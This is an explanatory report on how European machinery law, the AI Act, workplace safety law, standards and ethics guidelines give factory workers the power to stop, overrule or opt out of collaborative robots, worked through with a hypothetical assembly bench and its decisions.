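# Human final say and override rights over collaborative robots in European factories

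## What a collaborative robot is and what having the final say over it means

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot that works in a space people also use, usually with limited force or speed. Most industrial robots still run behind fences, and anyone who needs to reach one shuts it down first. Cobots work without a fence at least part of the time. They lift heavy parts, tighten screws, load machines or hold a workpiece in place, while a worker beside them does the jobs that need dexterity or judgement. The worker and the robot can get in each other's way, and what the robot does or proposes can conflict with the worker's judgement about whether the arm should move now, whether a part is good enough, or who does which task. European machinery law, AI law, workplace safety law, technical standards and agency guidance all affect who decides these questions. A person has the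 final say over one of them when they can reject what the machine proposes and decide it themselves. An override is the use of that power to stop, replace or reverse what the robot is doing or has decided.

At a hypothetical workbench that uses only ordinary technology, a cobot lifts 3 kg housings and holds them while a worker fits parts. A camera system trained on sample images marks each part pass or fail, and a separate program proposes the next task.

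### Why the application counts and not the arm

The arm at this bench would typically have rounded surfaces, a low top speed, a small payload and sensors that stop it when it hits something. MTC's *A Guide to Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, a handbook from a British research centre, describes these features but warns that the tool, the surrounding machinery and even the workpiece can still make the installation unsafe. The gripper may pinch, the housing may have a sharp edge, or the arm may press a hand against a fixture.

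EN ISO 10218-2, the European safety standard for robot installations, avoids the term "collaborative robot" altogether. The introduction to the current edition, published in Britain as BSI's *Robotics* (2025), explains that collaboration depends on the application, so only an application can be validated as collaborative. The application includes the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. The workpiece matters because similar tasks can carry different dangers, which the standard illustrates by comparing the handling of a small hot metal bolt with that of a large box of paper tissues.

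An employer who swaps the usual housing for one with an unfinished edge has to assess the changed application, even if the arm is unchanged. A cobot can also be part of an installation that is not collaborative. MTC and the firm Loop Technology built an annealing station in which an operator teaches a cobot its path by leading its tool along a pipe by hand, with the heat off. The cobot then goes into a cage and does the hot work alone. Conversely, a large conventional robot can share space with people if it has enough added sensors and control functions. "Cobot" is still a useful name for the machine, but it does not mean that an installation is safe.

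An application counts as collaborative if a person and a robot are inside the same safeguarded space during any part of the robot's sequence, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA). The example bench qualifies even if the arm spends most of each cycle fetching housings with nobody near it.

### How closely person and robot work together

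European agencies distinguish three levels of interaction between people and robots that share a space. In coexistence, they use the same area without a common task, as when a worker walks past a delivery robot in a corridor. In cooperation, they have a common goal but separate subtasks, as when a robot lays out parts and a worker assembles them. In collaboration, they divide the subtasks between them in time and space and have to adjust to each other, as when both lift and position a heavy object.

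The bench falls between cooperation and collaboration. *Human–robot interaction* (Riso and Adascalitei, 2024), a report for Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, describes collaboration as simultaneous work on one object or task, with subtasks that shift as the situation requires. The worker and the cobot handle the same housing at once, but as long as the arm always lifts and the worker always fits, the division of labour is as fixed as in cooperation. The software that proposes the next task brings the bench closer to full collaboration, and its proposals are something new that the worker can disagree with.

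Labels also vary. MTC uses "coexistence" where there is no shared workspace, and has a separate class, sequential collaboration, in which person and robot take turns in the shared space. One of its examples is a robot that holds a workpiece in position, powered but unable to move, while a person works on it. This describes the bench well for much of its cycle. In most installations, people and robots work together less closely than the word "collaborative" suggests. The International Federation of Robotics, cited in EU-OSHA's OSHwiki, finds that people and cobots mostly work side by side, each on their own task or one after the other.

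Every kind of interaction requires a way to keep the robot from injuring the person. There are four recognised methods, and an installation can combine them.

- Under monitored standstill, the robot stops when a person enters the shared space and stays powered but motionless, while the control system checks that it does not move. Once the person has left, the robot can carry on.
- Under hand-guided control, the robot moves only where the operator leads it, within limits on speed and position. When the operator lets go of the guiding device, the robot stops.
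- Under speed and separation monitoring, scanners, cameras or radar measure the distance between person and robot, and the robot can slow down as the gap narrows. If the gap falls below a safe minimum, which depends on how fast both are moving and how quickly the robot can brake, the robot stops.
- Under power and force limiting, person and robot can move at the same time and may touch, because the design keeps the force and pressure of a collision below set limits. Sensors in or on the arm detect the contact and stop it.

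At the bench, power and force limiting would suit the moment when the arm brings a housing in, and monitored standstill the time in which the worker fits parts. These methods protect the worker but do not give the worker a say over the robot. A scanner stops the arm because of a distance, regardless of what the worker wants, and under monitored standstill the robot may start again simply because the worker has stepped away. Only hand guiding makes the motion depend on a person's continuing decision. This is why it matters that, under the guidance in EU-OSHA's OSHwiki, operators must be able to stop the robot's movement with a single action, whichever method protects them.

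### Three powers that can come apart

The most familiar form of final say is a worker's power to stop the robot's motion, but it is a narrow one. A second is the power to decide which mode the robot runs in, how fast it runs, who does which task, and whether a part passes. A third is the power to opt out, which means choosing not to work with the robot or one of its functions, temporarily or permanently.

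Suppose the camera system passes a housing in which the worker has noticed a hairline crack beside a screw hole. The worker presses the stop button, and the arm halts with the housing in its gripper. But the screen at the bench has no field for disagreeing with a verdict. Only a supervisor can change one, and the supervisor is on another line. When the worker restarts the robot, it puts the cracked housing with the good ones. The worker no longer trusts the system and asks to assemble by hand for the rest of the shift, but the factory scrapped its last manual bench in the spring. The worker had full control over whether the arm moved, but no control over the verdict or over whether to keep working with the robot. An inspector who checked only for a stop button would have missed both problems.

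Conversely, a worker might be free to correct every verdict on the screen but unable to reach the stop button behind the arm.

Survey figures suggest that workers often have no clear procedure for challenging a computer program's decisions about their work. According to Eurofound's *EWCS 2024* (2025), interviewers for the European Working Conditions Survey questioned 36,644 workers in 35 countries face to face between February and November 2024. In the first results, published in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 16% of workers said that a computer program allocates their tasks, and 26% said that a program decides some element of their work. Just over half of the latter group, 15% of all workers, said that there was a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with the program. The rest, about one in nine of all workers, did not report one. The figures cover the whole economy, with banks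 and insurers well above the average, so they are at best a rough guide to work with cobots.

Workers may also not use a procedure that exists on paper. In *Advanced robotics and automation*, a literature review for EU-OSHA, Rosen, Heinold and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that workers tend to let a robot decide who does which physical task. They add that workers may feel less in control of the process when a system assigns tasks in real time. In 2022 they found such systems mostly in laboratories and very rarely in workplaces, so the task software is the least typical part of the example bench.

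### Who controls what

Several parties shape these powers before the worker arrives. The manufacturer builds the arm and its internal safety functions, meaning the control functions whose failure would put people at greater risk. The integrator combines the arm, gripper, camera and safeguards into a working installation. EN ISO 10218 follows this split, with the first part for manufacturers and the second for integrators, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. The integrator decides where the stop button sits, which protection method applies when, and whether the screen lets a worker correct a verdict. An employer with the right engineers can be its own integrator.

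The employer, whom the standard calls the user, controls staffing, pace targets, who may program the robot and who may only operate it, and whether anyone can move to another job for the afternoon. EU-OSHA's OSHwiki recommends clear agreements on who may program, operate and maintain the cobot. The operator controls only what the others have made available. In the incident with the cracked housing, the stop button worked because an integrator had installed it. The integrator, or the employer who ordered the system, chose to leave the field off the screen, and the employer alone was responsible for the missing manual bench.

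A workers' representative (a works councillor, a union officer, a safety delegate) does not control the robot directly but can press for a different design before the employer buys it, and can pursue a complaint that a single worker would drop. Many workplaces have no such representative. According to Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, 21% of employees in the EU have neither formal representation nor meetings at which they can express their views, and workers' ability to influence collective work processes has declined even as job quality improved in most other respects. Workers are also secondary in EN ISO 10218-2. BSI's edition names manufacturers, integrators and safety bodies as the parties for whom the document is relevant, and puts employers and employees among the "others" whom the resulting level of safety can affect, although all of these groups had the chance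 to take part in the drafting.

### How common cobots are and what workers report about them

Cobots are still uncommon in Europe. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 10% of respondents in industry reported using cobots in their workplace, according to EU-OSHA's OSHwiki. Across the whole workforce the share is only 3%, according to Eurofound's press release *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs*. Both figures are self-reported and depend on what each respondent took a cobot to be. Counts of machines are older and measure something different, but they also show a small segment. Riso and Adascalitei cite federation figures showing that cobots made up 7.5% of the robot market in 2021. They also report that a little over 16% of manufacturing firms in the EU used industrial robots of any kind in 2022, and that the vast majority of such robots cannot interact with people.

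EU-OSHA's OSHwiki also links cobots with more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more working alone. This is based on Riso and Adascalitei's analysis of EU-OSHA's OSH Pulse survey, a telephone poll of about 27,000 workers in the EU in spring 2022. They compared the roughly 3% who used "robots that interact with you" with everyone else, controlling for country, gender, age, education, type of contract, occupation and sector. The robot users were 11 percentage points more likely to say that digital technology sets the pace of their work, 8.7 points more likely to report more surveillance and 7 points more likely to report less autonomy. The differences for a heavier workload and for working alone were each about 5 points.

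This is a correlation. The poll surveyed each person only once, so it cannot show whether robots reduced workers' autonomy or whether employers who already run tightly paced work are more likely to buy robots. The broad wording of the questions weakens the link further. They covered robots of any kind, in hospitals and warehouses as well as factories. The question about autonomy concerned workplace digital technologies in general, so a respondent who reported losing autonomy may have been thinking of a handheld scanner or a scheduling program.

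Riso and Adascalitei present seven case studies alongside the survey and conclude from them that organisation and management choices, rather than the technology itself, caused the bad outcomes. Only one of the seven was a manufacturing plant. They concede that the participating firms were eager to share positive experiences and that managers may have picked the workers they spoke to, so the case studies probably give too favourable a picture. Their conclusion is still the more plausible reading, since the survey cannot separate the effects of a robot from those of the pace targets introduced with it. If it is right, workers in two factories with the same robot arm could have quite different amounts of control.

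## Which European rules and guidelines apply, and how binding each is

No single European document gives a worker the power to stop a cobot, overrule it or decline to work with it. A project team has to draw these powers from laws, which bind different firms from different dates, and from voluntary standards and guidelines. Which rules apply to the example bench, and how binding they are, depends mostly on when the bench goes into use, whether any of its AI protects people from injury, whether its software manages the people who work there, and whom each rule addresses.

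An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive requires governments to write its content into national law, so details can vary between countries. Standards are voluntary, although some give firms that follow them a legal advantage. Ethics guidelines have no legal force, but a buyer can write them into a purchase contract, and the supplier must then meet them.

### The date on which the bench goes into use

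The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) governs the design of new cobot installations until 20 January 2027, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces it. Both laws set essential health and safety requirements, including some for stops and operating modes. Under both, the manufacturer assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet the requirements, and affixes the CE marking to declare that the machine complies.

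Which law applies depends on the date the individual machine reaches the market or, if a firm builds it for itself, the date of first use. Interempresas' *Maquinaria agrícola*, an article in a Spanish trade magazine, explains that a farm machine that reaches the market after the changeover falls under the Regulation, even if the model has been in the catalogue for years and the customer signed the order in 2026. If the handover of the example bench slips from December to February, the bench falls under the Regulation instead of the earlier law. The changeover date still stood in late November 2026, when Interempresas' *Almacenes automáticos y Reglamento (UE) 2023/1230* discussed its effect on automated warehouses.

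An integrator who bought a robot arm in 2025 and finishes the bench in March 2027 has to meet the new Regulation for the bench, whatever the age of the arm. Under the Regulation, an arm without a tool or a task is "partly completed machinery" because it cannot perform a specific application by itself. The complete bench can perform one, so it counts as machinery.

The European Parliament and Council also count as a manufacturer anyone who builds machinery and puts it into service for their own use. An employer whose engineers combine a robot arm, a gripper and a camera in-house therefore has a manufacturer's duties for the resulting machine, as well as an employer's.

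A bench that is already running stays under the law that applied when it started, until somebody makes a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. For example, raising the arm's speed through a software setting would qualify if the employer then had to add a scanner and connect it to the safety controller. Adding a field to the screen so that the worker can correct the camera's verdict would normally not qualify, since it creates no new hazard, so employers need not leave the field off to avoid certifying the bench again.

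### What the 2025 robot standards are worth

A harmonised standard gains its legal effect when the European Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The manufacturer can choose a different design, but must then show, without the presumption, that the design is safe enough. The presumption is also limited to what the law requires, so if no essential requirement concerns a worker's right to correct a quality verdict, following a machinery standard does not show that the right is respected.

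The 2025 editions of the robot standard EN ISO 10218 are harmonised, but so far only under the outgoing Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the standard to the Directive's list on 7 September 2026. It also repeals the decision containing that list from 20 January 2027, so the listing lasts about four and a half months. A bench that reaches the market in February 2027 gets a presumption of conformity from these editions only if the Commission has listed them again under the Machinery Regulation.

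The Commission intends to carry over the vast majority of existing standards to the new Regulation. It expected to publish the first batch of references in the third quarter of 2026, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a meeting report by the federation of construction equipment makers. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the minutes of the same meeting, describes a review of around 670 standards against the Regulation. Where a standard does not cover a new requirement, for example on AI safety, the Commission will list it with a restriction. Such a restriction on the robot standard could keep the presumption of conformity for an ordinary stop button but remove it for a safety system that relies on machine learning. Before relying on a standard, a project team should check that its reference appears in the Official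 Journal and read any restriction printed beside it.

An unlisted standard can still be useful. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and also to consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability. For a cobot installation, the 2025 editions are the obvious benchmark for both.

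### Whether any of the AI protects people from injury

The camera at the example bench does not keep the arm away from anyone's hands, so it performs no safety function. The arm's power and force limiting is a safety function, but it typically uses conventional sensors and fixed limits. Industrial robots as such are not on the Machinery Regulation's list of machinery that needs special assessment procedures, and the manufacturer of this bench can assess its conformity without an outside body.

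That changes if the integrator adds a second camera that is trained to recognise hands and slows the arm when it detects one. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I, quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with such systems built in. For everything in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to assess products. If the machine-learning system is built into the machine, the notified body examines only that system. Certificates issued under the old Directive stay valid until they expire, but the European Commission says a machine with new AI safety functions may need a supplementary certificate.

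Nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. A camera system that goes on learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but the status of a model that the supplier trains once and freezes before shipping is disputable. One can argue that machine learning shaped its behaviour, so an independent check is just as necessary, or that a frozen model no longer evolves. Four federations of machinery makers complained of this uncertainty and asked for a delay of at least 24 months from the completion of the Commission's official guide to the Regulation. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, opposed the delay, partly because it considers independent assessment crucial where AI performs a safety function. By March 2026 the federations had dropped the request without giving reasons. The guide was still in preparation that April, and the Commission has confirmed that the guide will not be binding.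 A manufacturer who decides that a frozen model falls outside Part A therefore takes a legal risk that the guide can reduce but not remove.

Supporters and critics also disagree about how much independent checking machinery law still requires. industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial trade unions, notes that the 2023 negotiations cut the categories subject to third-party assessment from 25 to six. The two machine-learning categories are among the six, so legislators kept third-party assessment for them.

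### How Regulation 2026/1744 moved cobots out of the AI Act's direct reach

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is either a product or a safety component of one, and product law requires a third-party assessment. It is also high-risk under Article 6(2) if it serves one of the purposes in Annex III, which include managing workers. A high-risk system must allow human oversight, meaning people can understand, monitor, disregard and stop it.

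The AI Act's requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of its Annex I, alongside those laws. For products covered by Section B, the requirements have to be incorporated into the product law instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left the other eleven Section A laws in place. The supplier of the learned hand-detection camera therefore has no direct duty under the AI Act to provide for human oversight.

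The duty is supposed to return through machinery law. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation and apply by 2 August 2028. Delegated acts are rules the Commission can make itself unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months, or four if extended. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

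Regulation 2026/1744 also redefined "safety component". AI that a firm uses solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The example camera is not a safety component as long as its result only determines which stack a housing goes to. The exclusion would not apply if a wrong result could send the arm through the worker's space at an unsafe speed.

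The dispute over "self-evolving" could also affect whether a model is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, because that status depends on whether third-party assessment is required. If a frozen hand-detection model falls outside Part A of the Machinery Regulation, and nothing else about the machine requires a notified body, the model is probably not high-risk. The delegated acts would then not cover it, and its supplier would have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's general requirements.

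### The dispute over duplication

The legislators argued that applying both the AI Act and machinery law to the same machine might lead to overlaps, and that machinery is specific enough to justify its own regime. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change is intended to spare manufacturers from assessing an AI safety component under the AI Act and then assessing the complete machine again under machinery law. EUROGIP adds that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, and that the result will depend on the delegated acts.

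This benefit is smaller than it sounds. For products in Section A, the AI Act makes its requirements part of the conformity assessment under the product law, so it did not require two separate procedures. It also lets manufacturers integrate AI risks into their existing risk and quality management. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the recitals of the same Regulation that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". The remaining argument for the move is that engineers had to follow two legal texts and two families of standards, written by people with different backgrounds. That is a real burden for a small integrator, but it is a weaker argument than double certification.

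There is little evidence of the cost. According to IBF Solutions, the machinery federations gave figures of more than one million euros per platform architecture and up to five million for certain manufacturers. These figures come from the federations' second paper, which concerned cybersecurity rules and no longer mentioned AI. industriAll Europe asked whether the Commission and Parliament's rapporteur had any evidence that machinery's place in Section A was a disproportionate burden. The amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

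Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the unions' objection on behalf of ETUC in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, and which keeps no record that could explain why. They argue that such systems are no longer covered by clear, directly applicable rules, and that the replacement rules have not yet been written. They fear two years of uncertainty and weaker rules at the end of it.

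The limbo is the weaker half of this objection. Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, which is the date by which the delegated acts must now apply. The duty of human oversight would have started that same day if machinery had stayed in Section A, so the wait results from the postponement and not from moving machinery out of that section. At least for learning systems, Ståhl and Romani also go too far in writing that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From 20 January 2027 it requires third-party assessment of self-evolving safety functions, and it has an essential requirement for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. They are right that it contains nothing comparable to the AI Act's rules on data governance, bias and quality management.

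The fear of a weaker result is better founded. Under Section A, the duty would have applied automatically. Now the Commission has to draft it, and the word "reflect" leaves room for interpretation. The list of provisions to be carried over covers what suppliers must build and monitor, but it omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers firms that use high-risk systems. That article requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These duties fit poorly in the Machinery Regulation, which deals with design and construction. For AI safety functions in cobots, they will have to come from workplace safety law or national law.

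The new division has at least one odd result. Under Article 4 of the AI Act, firms should support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI systems. Read literally, the article applies to the quality camera, which is not high-risk, but not to a high-risk hand-detection camera, because only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Employers would be wise to train workers on both.

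Until the Commission has harmonised AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión de* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the listing of one such standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October. It covers quality management, so it does not specify how a worker should be able to overrule a robot. In response to this arrangement, Ståhl and Romani rightly argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

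### Software that allocates tasks or monitors workers

*The AI Omnibus*, by AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, points out that AI in machinery can affect the pace of work and the allocation of tasks, and that machinery law was not designed for such effects. The wording of Regulation 2026/1744 addresses this concern for one group of systems. Its exception for Section B products covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), the product-safety route. AI that is high-risk because it appears in Annex III should therefore stay directly under the AI Act, even if it runs on the computer that controls a cobot. This requires no action by the Commission or a court, although the reading would be safer if the regulation explicitly addressed systems that fit both descriptions.

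Annex III covers AI that firms use to allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The task software at the example bench is covered if it gives the fiddly jobs to whoever has been fastest this week, but not if it proposes the next job from the order queue and the stock of parts. A system that does not allocate tasks can also be covered. If the employer used AI to analyse how often each worker overrules the camera and fed the result into performance reviews, this would be monitoring under Annex III, and it would discourage workers from using the override that the screen gives them.

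The high-risk rules do not cover AI that sets one pace for everybody, because it is not a safety component and does not allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. AlgorithmWatch's criticism is correct on this point, but the gap existed before 2026.

Suppliers of a system that falls under Annex III are still exempt from the high-risk duties if they conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must document this assessment and register the system, and they cannot use the exception for systems that profile individuals. AlgorithmWatch objects that suppliers will now have to register less information, which makes wrong classifications harder to spot.

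The dates leave a larger gap, because the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 and cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that. The European Parliament and Council explain that what counts is when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. If a supplier lawfully sold one copy of the task software before that date, it can keep selling the same version, and neither the supplier nor the employer has to meet the high-risk rules for it. The AI Act's oversight rules may therefore never apply to software that a factory buys for its bench in 2026, unless the supplier redesigns it.

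Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people can usually demand human intervention and contest the outcome. The article could cover an automatic decision to cut someone's shifts, but a proposal to fit screws next will rarely have a significant enough effect.

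industriAll Europe quotes ETUC's Isabelle Schömann as saying that the AI Act did little to ensure that the introduction of AI at work respects workers' rights. ETUC wants legislation specifically on AI at work, through a planned Quality Jobs Act. The limits of Annex III make this a more persuasive demand than the dispute over Section A and Section B does, because they concern the second and third powers at the bench: deciding about the work, and stepping back from it.

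### Who has to act

The Machinery Regulation addresses manufacturers, including integrators and employers who build machines for their own use. It improves the machines that workers use but gives workers no rights against their employers. Member states may add rules to protect people who install or use machinery, as long as these rules do not require changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation.

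The employer's duties come mainly from the Framework Directive on workplace safety (89/391/EEC) and the directive on the use of work equipment (2009/104/EC). Governments have written both into national law, which can go further. The Framework Directive covers, among other things, consulting workers and their leaving the workplace when they are in serious danger. Both directives' requirements apply to a robot bench of any age, with or without AI, so an employer cannot answer a complaint about an unsafe bench by showing that it was lawful when it was delivered.

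The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. In a factory, the provider is usually the software supplier and the deployer is the employer. An employer who develops the task software in-house is both.

### What the guidelines ask for

In its resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules on robotics, years before the AI Act, the European Parliament called for humans to have control over intelligent machines at all times. It annexed a proposed charter containing a code for engineers and model "licences" for designers and users. Under the designers' licence, designers should build in obvious opt-out mechanisms, or kill switches, consistent with reasonable design objectives. "Opt-out" here means switching the robot off, which is narrower than a worker's choice not to work with it. The code for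 engineers includes reversibility, the idea that a robot should be able to undo its last action or sequence of actions so that the user can return to an earlier stage of the work. Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation, but the resolution itself created no duties for designers, and the charter never became law.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other organisations, introduced its "human in command" approach in a May 2017 opinion, which said that machines should remain machines and people should keep control over them at all times. This control includes deciding whether, when and how to use AI, and which tasks to give it. In its 2021 opinion on the draft AI Act, the Committee recommended reserving certain decisions for humans in areas including labour relations. The final Act regulates AI systems in these areas but does not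 reserve the decisions for people. A January 2025 opinion on "pro-worker AI" called for more protection at work, but the Committee was divided, and opponents put forward a counter-opinion. The Committee issued its opinion on the Digital Omnibus on 18 March 2026, about seven weeks before negotiators agreed to move machinery.

The most detailed account of override comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had appointed. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, the group described three forms of oversight:

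- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered impossible or undesirable in many cases.
- With a human on the loop, a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation.
- With a human in command, a person oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it. This can include deciding not to use it in a particular situation, or making sure that someone can override its decisions.

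The group added that a system over which people have less control needs more extensive testing and stricter governance. In July 2020 it turned the guidelines into a questionnaire, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (ALTAI). A firm that completes it has to consider whether there is a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, whether the people who oversee the system have had specific training, and whether anything prevents users from relying on it too much. The firm also has to consider whether it informed and consulted workers and their representatives before introducing the system. A firm can answer no to all of these questions without breaking any rule. The AI Act does encourage voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk, and mentions the ethics guidelines as a possible basis for them.

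The framework agreement on digitalisation of June 2020 has a different kind of authority, because the workers and employers it affects negotiated it through their organisations. ETUC signed for the unions, and BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP for private and public employers. Its chapter on AI sets out the "human in control" principle, that human control over machines and AI should be guaranteed at work. Where a firm uses AI in personnel matters such as recruitment, promotion, dismissal or performance analysis, an affected worker can request human intervention or contest the decision. The signatories committed their national member organisations to implementing the agreement within three years, using each country's procedures. They did not ask the EU to turn it into a directive, so a worker cannot normally rely on it in court unless a national law or collective agreement incorporates it.

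### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Force | Dates | Power it helps protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Manufacturers, including integrators | Binding through national law | Until 19 January 2027 | Stopping the robot |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Manufacturers, including employers who build for their own use | Binding directly | From 20 January 2027 | Stopping the robot and selecting its mode |
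| Delegated acts required by Regulation 2026/1744 | Manufacturers of machinery with high-risk AI | Binding once in force | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | Overruling AI that performs a safety function |
| AI Act, Annex III | Software providers and employers | Binding directly | From 2 December 2027, for new or significantly changed systems | Overruling AI that allocates tasks by personal traits or monitors workers |
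| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Employers, as users of personal data | Binding directly | Since May 2018 | Contesting fully automated decisions with serious effects |
| Workplace safety directives | Employers | Binding through national law | In force | Leaving serious danger, being consulted |
| EN ISO 10218:2025 | Manufacturers and integrators | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity while listed | Listed under the Directive from 7 September 2026 to 19 January 2027; needs its own listing under the Regulation | Stopping the robot and selecting its mode |
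| Parliament's robotics resolution | The Commission; its annex addresses designers and users | Not binding | February 2017 | Switching the robot off, undoing its actions |
| Economic and Social Committee opinions | EU institutions | Advisory | 2017 to 2026 | Deciding whether and how to use AI |
| Ethics guidelines and ALTAI | Firms that develop or use AI | Voluntary | April 2019 and July 2020 | Overriding a decision, not using the system |
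| Social partners' agreement | National employers' organisations and unions | Commits the signatories' members, but is not legislation | June 2020 | Human control at work, contesting personnel decisions |

### Where the guidelines ask for more than the law

In the incident with the cracked housing, machinery law requires the stop button, but no binding EU product rule requires the missing field on the screen. The camera is not a safety component and does not manage workers, and the quality of a housing is up to the employer as long as nobody gets hurt. The expert group's guidelines cover this case because they apply to AI systems in general and treat the ability to override a decision as one way of keeping a human in command. A team that works through ALTAI before ordering the bench would at least have to ask how a worker can intervene.

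Reversibility goes beyond the law in another respect. A stop function only halts a movement, whereas a robot built to the 2017 code would let the worker undo the last step and retrieve the cracked housing. This is easy to program for a bench that moves 3 kg housings between two stacks, but it would make little sense for a robot that has just drilled a hole.

"Human in command" includes the option of not using a system in a particular situation, which binding law does not generally provide except in cases of danger. But neither the Committee nor the expert group specifies that the human must be the person at the bench. A plant manager who decides each spring which lines will use cobots is a human in command, even if a late-shift worker whose manual bench was scrapped has no alternative to the robot. The social partners' agreement comes closer to giving individual workers a say, because it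 includes a right to contest decisions, but only on personnel matters.

Machinery law is stricter about stopping, however, because under it a robot cannot be sold without a stop function. The 2017 resolution calls for a kill switch only so far as this is consistent with reasonable design objectives, and ALTAI just includes a question on whether there is a stop button.

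## Deciding which decisions the worker keeps

The project team has to write its own list of the decisions the worker keeps, preferably before the integrator programs the bench, because each one becomes a button, a field on the screen or a point at which the arm waits. Without a list, the integrator's default settings determine who has the final say, as happened with the missing field for correcting the camera.

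### How to list the decisions

The team can start by following a single housing through the bench and writing down every point where things could go differently. The arm could fetch the housing now or later, move faster or slower, and hold it higher or lower. The worker could fit the seal before or after the bracket. The team then repeats the exercise for a bad day, when a screw jams, a delivery arrives late, the camera passes a doubtful part, or a colleague walks up to ask a question.

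For each decision, the team notes where the proposal comes from, who can reject it, and what happens if nobody reacts. The last of these is easy to overlook. Workers can intervene whether the arm waits for their signal or moves on after 25 seconds unless somebody stops it, but they control the timing only if it waits.

The entries should be narrow, because a single level of automation is too coarse to describe the example bench, where the worker may choose the order of assembly but cannot change the arm's top speed. Researchers often place a whole system on one scale, such as the ten levels between fully manual and fully automatic described in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues, 2023).

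Who should make a decision depends on whether a mistake could injure someone, who has the relevant information, how long the decision takes and how easily someone can undo it. For example, the worker can see a hairline crack in a housing, while the supervisor knows which customer is waiting. Neither can tell by looking how much pressure a collision with the robot would put on a hand.

### The example bench, decision by decision

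The table shows one reasonable assignment for the bench. The numbers refer to sections of Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

| Decision | Who has the final say | What the Machinery Regulation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the arm | Anyone who can reach a stop control | A stop control at each workstation, with priority over start controls (1.2.4) |
| Starting the first cycle | The worker, after checking that nobody is in the way | A deliberate action on a control (1.2.3) |
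| Restarting after a stop | The worker, or a technician after a fault | A deliberate action, unless the machine is in automatic mode and can restart without danger (1.2.3) |
| Bringing in the next housing | The worker, at the press of a button | Taking account of the principle of avoiding a machine-determined work rate (1.1.6) |
| Operating mode | The worker for normal production, a trained setter for teaching and maintenance | A lockable selector, or a method that reserves some functions for certain operators, if the modes need different safeguards (1.2.5) |
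| Speed of the arm | The worker, up to the limit from the risk assessment | No change that could create danger (1.2.1) |
| Force limit, top speed, safety distances | The manufacturer, on the basis of a risk assessment | No change by operators or by the machine that could create danger (1.2.1) |
| Height at which the arm holds the housing | The worker, within a range that the integrator has checked | Allowing for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina (1.1.6) |
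| Order of assembly steps | The worker, where the product allows more than one order | No specific rule |
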